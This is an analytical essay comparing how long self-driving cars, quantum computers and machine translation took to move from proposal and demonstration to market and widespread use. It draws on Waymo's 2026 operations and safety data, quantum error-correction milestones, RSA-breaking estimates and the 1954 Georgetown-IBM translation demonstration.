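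This comparison is rough, because most of the interventions in 1995 did not prevent a crash, and city streets are harder than motorways. Karpathy's rule is one engineer's impression, and later nines may well take more work than earlier ones, because rarer failures are harder to study. In an afternoon of test drives, a team can fix a failure that happens every ten miles, but it may wait months to see a failure twice if it happens every 200,000 miles.

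Many of the remaining failures come from situations that are individually rare. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes one outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk towards it three times to make it back away before it turned round, probably with the help of a remote employee. A human driver would have understood that the truck was not going to move and would have left. Engineers could program the software to handle pallets, but other rare situations would still cause failures.

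Companies then have to prove that the cars are safe, which takes an enormous number of miles. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below r, a company must drive far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

miles needed = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was below the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026, 17 years after the project began. A single death would raise the number of miles required, and miles driven with an old version of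 the software are weaker evidence about a new one. Injury crashes are common enough that less than a million miles without one would be enough to show a lower injury rate. A company can therefore show fairly early that its cars injure fewer people, but it needs a large fleet on the road to show that they kill fewer.

Regulation delayed some launches but doesn't explain most of the wait. Arizona began inviting companies to test self-driving cars in 2015 and set few conditions, yet Waymo did not open its driverless service there until 2020. California requires separate permits for testing, driverless operation and charging passengers, and its regulators can stop a company quickly. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. California suspended Cruise's permits,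 and General Motors shut down the service in December 2024.

Driverless cars also depend on human help. When the software is uncertain, remote employees look at the car's camera images and tell it what to do, though they don't steer it. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. Remote support can fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the remote staff fell behind. Stationary cars blocked junctions until the company paused the service.

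Brooks wrote that companies don't publish how often remote staff help their cars, and that people believed it was every few miles. California data suggest it happens less often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles. Some of the difference could come from what counts as help, since a car may be able to get advice without stopping. Still, four stops per hundred rides is few enough for one employee to look after many cars.

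Finally, a company has to expand city by city. Waymo's driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. In each city, Waymo drives the streets with employees at the wheel, builds depots, and then admits passengers gradually. It opened rides in San Diego and Tampa to people on a waiting list in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and to everyone six weeks later, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

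Brooks thinks the industry made all this harder than it had to be. New forms of transport have usually come with new infrastructure, such as railway tracks and airports, but technology companies assumed the roads would stay the same and the car would do everything. He believes self-driving cars could have arrived much sooner if governments had put equipment in the roads to help them. Earlier attempts give some reason for doubt. General Motors and RCA tried this in the 1950s, and a federal programme that began in 1991 demonstrated cars following magnets in a California freeway in 1997. Both systems worked on a test stretch, but nobody wanted to pay to equip the rest of the road network, which would have been of little use until many people owned suitable cars.

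### Forecasts and outcomes

Companies expected the last stage to take a few years at most.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo offered rides to selected Phoenix residents in 2017, with an employee at the wheel |
| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | In 2025 Tesla owners still had to supervise the software |
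| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, which was developing the software, in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: orders for up to 62,000 minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars | A fleet of 1,500 in May 2025 and about 4,500 in November 2026 |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About 30 in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each |

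Brin's forecast held up because he predicted only that people would try the cars, while the other forecasts were for cars that needed no driver or for fleets of tens of thousands.

Waymo's orders are especially informative because the company already had the best technology and had tested cars without drivers in Arizona. "Up to 62,000" was a maximum, not a commitment, but no company negotiates for that many minivans unless it thinks it may soon need them. Eight years later, Waymo's whole fleet was about a fourteenth of that number. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo when it placed the orders, told the Financial Times in 2021 that the work had been "an extraordinary grind". He called it a bigger challenge than putting a rocket into orbit, because a car has to do its job safely over and over again. In 2018 Waymo's cars could complete almost any single trip, and the company seems to have judged how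 much work remained from that, although the cars still had to become reliable over many trips.

Musk has kept making similar forecasts. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. Brooks records that in October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November he changed this to doubling the fleet, which would have meant about 60. He also wanted Tesla's robotaxi service to enter Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but it reached none of them in time.

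Brooks has kept the most systematic record of such forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He distinguishes the speed of new ideas from the speeds of hype, deployment and economic change. He also tracks 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of these had come due by the January 2026 edition, and by his count none had come true, even late.

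Brooks's own record on self-driving cars is better, but it includes a large error in the other direction. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't consider it truly driverless, because remote staff help the cars. Their help affects the cost of the service, but passengers can still ride across San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

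Brooks has done better at predicting expansion. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In January 2026 he noted that Waymo planned to expand from five cities to ten that year, and would then have to reach 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo exceeded that plan, but it would still have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027. In a later update Brooks reported that he had scored every prediction dated before 2030, across all three subjects, with 19 still to score.

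### Late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. The company counts 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), while Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These areas include Denver, where it snows heavily, a condition Waymo had avoided in its earlier markets. In October the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In November it recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It was giving more than half a million rides a week that month (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

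California accounts for most of those rides and publishes detailed figures. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But the months before had been weak, and the total for July to September was 3% below the previous quarter's. Between the two quarters, the miles driven rose 18%, and the share driven without passengers rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

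Driving without passengers costs money, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, is still spending heavily. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also contains other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is not public. But a service that still depends on its parent's money could shrink for reasons unrelated to how well its cars drive.

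The evidence on safety is strong for city streets. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% below its estimate for human drivers in the same places. That estimate is adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and without the adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS researchers separately analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only those that a reasonable person would have reported, and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

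Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026. The company paused freeway rides in May after cars entered construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Rides resumed at the end of July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide.

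Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated its software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. Federal investigators were also looking into cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent it. Human drivers handle all these situations routinely. Dickmanns started with the easy case in 1987, when his van drove on an empty freeway. Almost forty years later, Waymo's cars could drive well in much of San Francisco but still could not reliably recognise a closed freeway lane.

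According to Brooks's January 2026 review, Waymo's American competitors were far behind. Zoox, which Amazon owns, was giving free rides in vehicles without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla had reportedly begun running some cars in Austin with nobody on board, but still put an employee in those that carried paying passengers. Brooks expects only Waymo and Zoox to matter, and thinks that if both fail, American investors will give up on self-driving cars for many years.

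China is the other large market. Baidu, the search company, began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. It reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities.

### The share of all driving

The solar example defined widespread use as a fifth of the peak. If the peak for self-driving cars is the latest figure, half a million weekly rides, they reached widespread use in August 2024, when Waymo passed 100,000. That result is absurd, because the cars operated in only a handful of cities at the time. The definition should instead use an estimate of how many people might eventually use the technology, and the obvious estimate is all car travel.

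By that measure, self-driving cars have barely come into use. In the places that IIHS studied, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, while people drove 222 billion, more than 4,000 times as many. The company's total had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to a June post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It recently drove about 50 million miles in three months, a rate of 200 million a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about one mile in 16,000.

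Self-driving cars might never replace private ones, in which case the market for taxis and ride-hailing would be a fairer estimate of their maximum use. They have well under a fifth of that market too. Lyft, the smaller of the two main American ride-hailing companies, provided about 18 million rides a week in mid-2025, about 35 times as many as Waymo provided in late 2026.

Waymo would have to drive 3,300 times as many miles to reach a fifth of American car travel. If its mileage doubled every year, as it nearly did in California in the year to September 2026, that would take about 12 years. If its mileage grew 50% a year, as its September rides did, it would take 20. Early growth rates seldom last, as German solar power showed, so neither figure is a forecast. But they suggest that even with rapid growth, widespread use would be more than a decade away.

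### The four dates

The task is to drive a car on a road without a person controlling it. A person steered the 1925 car by radio, so it counts only as the proposal.

| Date | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 1925 (Houdina's radio-controlled car) |
| First demonstration | 1987 (Dickmanns's van), or 2007 for driving in a town |
| Market introduction | 2020 (Waymo in Phoenix), or 2018 with an employee at the wheel |
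| Widespread use | Unfinished: at least 39 years after the first demonstration and 6 after market introduction |

Self-driving cars took 62 years to go from proposal to demonstration and 33 from demonstration to market, close to the 71 and 37 years for solar cells.

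## Quantum computers

Companies have sold quantum computers since 2011, but by the end of 2026 nobody had shown beyond dispute that one could do a practical job better than an ordinary computer. Physicists proposed these machines in the 1980s and ran the first small programs on them in 1998. Most forecasts are about using them to break the encryption that protects much of the internet. Researchers keep finding ways to do that with fewer qubits, the quantum version of bits, so a forecaster has to track both the machines' progress and the size of machine required.

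### How a quantum computer calculates

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system, such as a single atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, that can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Physicists describe that combination with two numbers, called amplitudes. Describing two qubits takes four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and describing n qubits takes 2^n. For 70 qubits that is about 10^21 numbers, more than any supercomputer can hold in memory.

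Measuring the qubits gives a single string of 0s and 1s, not the amplitudes themselves. The probability of each string is the square of its amplitude's size. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations, called gates, that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to arrange this for only a few kinds of problem, so a quantum computer would not speed up most everyday computing.

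Factoring is one of those problems. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only because ordinary computers cannot find the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, worked out how a quantum computer could. To factor 15, for example, his method can use the powers of 7. When divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period, so Shor's method uses a quantum computer for that step.

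### Errors and logical qubits

Heat, stray fields and imperfect control disturb qubits. On the IBM chip described below, about one in 550 two-qubit gates went wrong. Factoring a large number takes billions of gates, so a calculation without error correction would fail.

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, so an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. In 1995 Shor solved both problems by spreading the state of one "logical" qubit over nine physical ones and checking whether groups of them agreed, without measuring their values. An ordinary computer can work out from the disagreements which error probably occurred.

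The best-studied scheme, the surface code, arranges the physical qubits in a grid. A grid of width d needs 2d² − 1 of them, and its error rate is roughly

logical error rate ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is a threshold of around 1%, and A is a constant. Below the threshold, a larger grid makes fewer errors. Above it, the added qubits cause more errors than they fix.

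In 2024 Google showed a chip called Willow working below the error-correction threshold. Each time the team widened the grid of qubits, from 3 to 5 and then to 7, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1. The largest grid kept its information more than twice as long as the best physical qubit, but it still failed about once in 700 rounds of checking. At the same rate of improvement, reducing that to one failure in a million rounds would take a grid of width 27, which uses 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit.

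Error detection needs fewer extra qubits than error correction because the machine discards any run in which a check fails instead of repairing the error, but longer calculations leave fewer usable runs. News reports often count error-detected and error-corrected logical qubits together.

### From Feynman to Google's sampling experiment

The physicist Richard Feynman argued in a 1981 talk, published the next year, that ordinary computers could never simulate quantum physics efficiently but a computer made of quantum parts could. In 1985 David Deutsch of Oxford University described a universal quantum computer, which could run any quantum program. The field stayed small until Shor's algorithm gave governments a reason to fund it.

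In 1998 teams at Oxford and in California ran the first quantum algorithms on two qubits. Their qubits were the nuclei of atoms in a liquid, controlled with radio pulses. One algorithm determined whether a function gives the same output for 0 and for 1, using one evaluation where an ordinary computer needs two. If a single quantum gate counts as a demonstration, the first was in 1995, by a team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2001 an IBM team factored 15 with seven qubits. The liquid method could not handle many more qubits, because its signal weakens with each one added.

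D-Wave, a Canadian company, sold a 128-qubit machine to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin in 2011, reportedly for about $10 million. The machine was an annealer, which looks for good solutions to optimisation problems by settling into a state of low energy. It could not run Shor's algorithm. In 2014 physicists who tested a later model found no speed advantage over ordinary computers. IBM put a five-qubit general-purpose machine on the internet in 2016 for anyone to use free.

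In 2019 Google ran random gates on 53 qubits and collected a million of the resulting bit strings in 200 seconds. The strings had no practical use, but Google chose the task because it is hard for ordinary computers to simulate. It estimated that the world's fastest supercomputer would need 10,000 years. IBM immediately replied that two and a half days would be enough if the supercomputer also used its disks. A Chinese group later did an equivalent job in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), and by 2024 another group with 1,432 GPUs was faster than Google's chip. Google had based its estimate on the best method it knew of in 2019. By the time ordinary computers caught up, quantum teams had moved on to larger circuits.

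### Late 2026

The same contest took only weeks in 2026. In July, a team from IBM and the University of Chicago reported a sampling experiment with 70 logical qubits on 97 physical ones. In August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) described how the experiment had been reproduced on classical hardware. Because the qubits formed a chain with two open ends, the simulation could work from one end to the other instead of following all 2^70 amplitudes through time, and the largest table it had to store had 2^35 entries. Calculating the probability of every string IBM had published took 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs, compared with 16.1 minutes for the quantum run. The results agreed with IBM's estimate of the experiment's accuracy.

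IBM's team then joined the ends of the chain to make a ring, which defeats that method, and added the three critics to the paper. The revised version, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), reports collecting 1,389 strings in 14.5 minutes, using 64 logical qubits on 76 physical ones. The fidelity was estimated at 0.349 or more, where 1 is a perfect result. Earlier sampling experiments on the largest circuits had reached only about 0.001. The chip detected errors but did not correct them, and the team kept only about one run in 2,600. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this approach cannot scale indefinitely and that someone may still find a better classical method. Manabe and colleagues point out that the task is not meant as an application.

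Simulating materials is closer to what Feynman had in mind and could be useful. IBM (2026) worked with the software company Qedma to model the behaviour of materials on up to 74 qubits, and reported that several leading classical methods gave inconsistent answers. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes a similar result with another company, Algorithmiq. These are the strongest candidates for a valuable task that ordinary computers can't do. But when classical methods give different answers, researchers have no known right answer to compare with the quantum result, so confidence in it depends on checks of the machine itself. IBM supports a public tracker where other researchers can challenge such claims, and expects the debate to continue.

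D-Wave's experience is a reason to wait for other researchers to challenge such claims before accepting them. In March 2025 the company announced that its annealer had run a simulation of magnetic materials that no supercomputer could match, and called this a useful real-world problem. Groups in New York and Lausanne soon simulated parts of the same problem on ordinary computers, though D-Wave replied that they had not matched its hardest cases. Similar caution applies to the report in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) that an IBM machine did in 19 seconds what could take a supercomputer a century.

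Counts of logical qubits also need care, because some experiments only detect errors while others correct them. The company Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms using only error detection, according to Ivezic's *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026). Quantinuum, which builds computers from charged atoms, and the bank JPMorganChase used error correction, and their largest run of an optimisation algorithm had 12 logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026).

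| Experiment | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Treatment of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 1 | About 100 | Corrected |
| IBM and Chicago, 2026 | 64 | 76 | Detected, bad runs discarded |
| Infleqtion, 2026 | 30 | 80 | Detected |
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase, 2026 | 12 | 97 | Corrected, but without full protection for the whole calculation |

Companies don't agree on what should count as a logical qubit. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed four conditions for a logical qubit that could be part of a large machine. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applies these conditions to ten studies.

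In late 2026, Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, according to *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026). In *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026), Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories says a scaled-up version could become reliable enough for useful work with "less than a million physical qubits". In December, the company also ran a protected calculation while GPUs worked out the errors as they happened, according to *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026). Long calculations need this because errors would otherwise pile up.

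Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones from 21 companies, of which 27 have been delivered and only two have slipped. But many of the delivered ones, including Google's Willow and D-Wave's latest annealer, were announced on the date they were achieved, so they were never forecasts and don't show that company roadmaps are reliable. Google's goals of a long-lasting logical qubit and a machine with a million physical qubits, both announced in 2023, have no target date. IBM did set a date, saying in 2025 that it would deliver a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029.

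A few critics doubt that any large quantum computer will work. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that errors in large quantum systems will be correlated in ways that defeat error correction. Google's 2024 result is evidence against this, though only at the scale of one logical qubit. Most experts who answered a 2024 survey thought ordinary engineering difficulties were a more likely obstacle than undiscovered physics.

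### How the target moves

The usual benchmark is RSA-2048 encryption, which uses numbers 2,048 binary digits long. The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break it has fallen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2012.

| Year of estimate | Physical qubits | Running time or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1 billion | Surface code |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
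| 2026 | Under 100,000 | A denser code and aggressive assumptions |

The 2012 figure appears in KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) based its estimate on a flat grid of qubits, one error per thousand gates and a round of checks every microsecond. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept those assumptions, so the 20-fold reduction between the two estimates came entirely from better methods rather than better machines.

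Gidney reduced the number of qubits partly by accepting a longer computation. The formulas from 2019 give about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, a basic three-qubit operation. His newer design needs only 1,399 logical qubits, but 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. It also stores idle logical qubits more compactly and uses a more efficient method, called cultivation, to prepare the special states that these gates consume. The older design would occupy 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours, while a million qubits running for a full week would come to 168 million. The newer design therefore needs a much smaller machine but does not necessarily reduce the total work by much.

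The machines improved too, but their size grew more slowly. Google's chips went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, and the individual qubits became more reliable. The ratio of qubits required to qubits available fell about 40-fold, with better methods accounting for a factor of 20. Better methods can also lead to better hardware. In October 2026, for example, Google demonstrated cultivation on Willow.

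The 2026 estimate differs in depending on hardware as well as mathematics. It uses codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones, but these codes need connections between distant qubits, which a flat grid doesn't have. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions*, calls the estimate's assumptions aggressive. The estimates can't keep falling at this pace. Gidney's method would need about 1,400 qubits even if they were perfect, so going below that number would require a new algorithm.

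Besides more qubits, quantum computers need to run more gates with fewer errors. The calculation Gidney describes uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, each of which typically takes several T gates. IBM's 2026 experiment included 314 T gates. Even if each Toffoli gate failed once in 200,000 times, the rate reported for Helios, the calculation would have more than 30,000 errors.

The code chosen as the target has also changed. Much of the internet now uses elliptic-curve encryption, which has shorter keys. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that breaking the version used by Bitcoin and Ethereum would take roughly 1,200 to 2,330 logical qubits. Gidney's estimate for RSA-2048, 1,399, falls within that range, but the elliptic-curve calculation is shorter, and Ivezic estimates that it needs about half as many physical qubits. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, argues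 that the focus on RSA-2048 has therefore become misleading. ISACA's *Preparing for a Quantum Future* reports a Caltech estimate of only 10,000 to 20,000 qubits and a possible date of 2030, but does not specify the type of encryption. A forecaster who switched from RSA to elliptic-curve encryption, which is easier to break, would get an earlier date even if quantum computers had not improved.

Organizations are moving to encryption that quantum computers are not expected to break. The United States issued its first standards for such encryption in 2024, and Google plans to convert its authentication services by 2029. Codebreakers could still use a quantum computer to decrypt messages they recorded before the switch. But Klaus Mølmer, a physicist at the University of Copenhagen, expects the switch to weaken the case for funding a quantum computer to factor large numbers.

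### What experts expect

Michele Mosca, who took part in the 1998 Oxford experiment, and Marco Piani have surveyed quantum researchers every year since 2019. They ask how likely it is that, within various periods, someone will build a machine able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. Gidney's 2025 design might not qualify, since it could take up to a week. Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, and they declare this as a possible conflict of interest.

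The latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* by Mosca and Piani, gives an average chance of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. Each average is a range because respondents choose from seven ranges. Of the 26 experts, seven put the ten-year chance below 5% and six put it above 70%.

| Edition | Experts | Average chance within ten years | End of the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
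| 2022 | 40 | Up to 27% | 2032 |
| 2023 | 37 | Up to 31% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 2034 |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 2035 |

The ten-year chance rises with every edition, but it would rise even if expectations stayed the same, because each ten-year period ends a year later. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives a low average of 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, an increase of about four percentage points per year. The high average rose by three or four points a year between the 2022 and 2024 editions, about what the passing of time alone would produce. Mosca and Piani likewise found that the chance for any fixed year had stayed roughly the same since 2019, especially among people who answered every time, so the expected date had stayed roughly the same too.

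The 2025 edition broke that pattern. On the low averages, the 2024 answers implied a 28% chance by about 2036 and a 51% chance by about 2042. The 2025 answers implied the same chances by 2035 and 2040. The experts had therefore shortened the expected wait by one or two years more than the year that had passed.

Some of the jump could be noise. The sample has shrunk every year since 2022, and in a group of 26 a few people can shift the average noticeably. It includes nobody based in China. Ivezic also notes that important papers came out just after the survey closed, which might have raised the estimates further. But his summary overstates the jump by giving the low average for 2024 as 14% instead of 19%.

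Over a longer period, the acceleration disappears. Experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than those surveyed in 2025, and Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in between to a reassessment after the pandemic. Inside Quantum Technology summarised the 2021 edition, which surveyed nearly fifty experts, as a middle estimate of fifteen years, or 2036. In 2025, half the experts gave about even odds or better by 2035. The expected wait had shortened by about five years while four years passed, and that difference of about one year is too small to mean much when "about even" covers anything from 30% to 70%.

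### The transistor comparison

Researchers often compare today's quantum computers with early transistors. David Awschalom of the University of Chicago and several colleagues made this comparison in *Science* in December 2025, arguing that quantum devices now work but need decades of engineering to reach their full potential. If the comparison holds, slow progress so far is no reason for pessimism, since nobody could have foreseen the modern computer from the first transistor.

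The dates fit the comparison with transistors less well. Bell Laboratories built the first transistor in December 1947. Hearing aids with transistors were on sale by early 1953 and transistor radios by the end of 1954, and the first microprocessor followed in 1971. If the 1998 experiments correspond to the first transistor, quantum computers have had 28 years, four more than it took to get from the transistor to the microprocessor. They have had only two years if Google's 2024 result is the right match. The comparison can therefore support almost any forecast, depending on which quantum result is treated as the equivalent of the first transistor.

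Transistors were also easier to bring to market. A single transistor could amplify sound in a hearing aid, replacing a vacuum tube that customers already paid for, and early sales helped fund better ones. A single logical qubit does nothing that an ordinary computer can't, and quantum computers need hundreds or thousands of them before they can earn money by solving problems. Until then, they depend on governments, investors and customers who want to experiment. They also have to beat ordinary computers that keep improving, as Google found after 2019.

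### What an unfinished case can show

Quantum computers have gone at least 28 years from first demonstration without reaching widespread use, so not every new technology now does so within a generation. They could take 35 years or 70, or never become widely used. Leaving them out of an average would bias the result towards quick successes.

The run of results since 2024 is good evidence that research has sped up. But it is little evidence about the total time to practical use, because striking results can be followed by a long delay. Self-driving cars had such a run in 1995, when driverless taxis were still 25 years away. If a code-breaking machine arrives in 2040, in line with the survey's averages, it will come 46 years after Shor's algorithm and 42 years after the first two-qubit programs, which would not be unusually fast for a new technology.

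### The four dates

The task here is to run a calculation on qubits, however small.

| Date | Quantum computers |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 1981 (Feynman's talk), or 1985 for a universal machine (Deutsch) |
| First demonstration | 1998 (two-qubit algorithms) |
| Market introduction | 2016 (IBM's online machine), or 2011 for D-Wave's annealer |
| Widespread use | Unfinished: at least 28 years after the first demonstration and 10 after market introduction |

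Quantum computers took 18 years to go from demonstration to market, about half as long as solar cells or self-driving cars. This does not show that development is getting faster, because quantum computers went on the market before they were useful. IBM could open a five-qubit machine to the public because its users wanted to learn how to program one, whereas Waymo could not sell driverless rides until its cars could complete them safely. If reaching the market required solving customers' problems better than an ordinary computer does, quantum computers would not have reached it yet.

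## Machine translation and chatbots

Like quantum computers, translation programs went on sale long before most people had a use for them. A computer first translated Russian in public in 1954, and one of the project's leaders thought practical systems might be three to five years away. Almost six decades passed before 200 million people were using a translation program. Chatbots grew out of the same research but seem to have found users quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, and people who think technologies now arrive faster often cite it.

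### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page.

The program, a joint project of IBM and Georgetown University, had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, stems and endings. Hutchins (2004) explains the rules in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, and code numbers on the neighbouring entries determined which one the computer printed. The stem "ugl-", for example, became "angle" before the ending "-a" and "coal" before "-ya". Another rule swapped two adjacent words, turning the Russian "general major" into "major general".

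The developers had chosen the sentences to suit the rules. The linguist Paul Garvin, who wrote the rules, later published 49 of the team's roughly 60 sentences. The set contained no questions or negatives, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes." With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more sentences of that kind. But the sentences on general subjects, which impressed the reporters most, worked only because Garvin had written dictionary entries specifically for them.

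Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. One newspaper reported his estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Nothing in the demonstration supported that estimate, because it applied only six rules to 60 chosen sentences, which is little evidence of how many rules other text would need. Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, and its researchers abandoned the 1954 method within months. Hutchins thinks Dostert's main aim had been to attract such money.

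### The 1966 report

By 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation research were losing patience, and they appointed a committee, known as ALPAC, to review it. The committee concluded in its 1966 report that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

*The Present State of Machine Translation*, the National Academies committee's chapter on existing systems, describes a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Those who read the computer's raw output were 21% slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Some programs printed several meanings for a word and left the choice to the reader, so a list of plants included "onion/bow". When Georgetown tried correcting the output by hand in 1962, the work took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

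The chapter also reprints sentences from 1954 and points out that they are easier to read than the output of ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, since the later programs had to translate a real article on space biology. He is right that the comparison was unfair, but it also shows how badly the 1954 demonstration had misled people about the difficulty of the general task.

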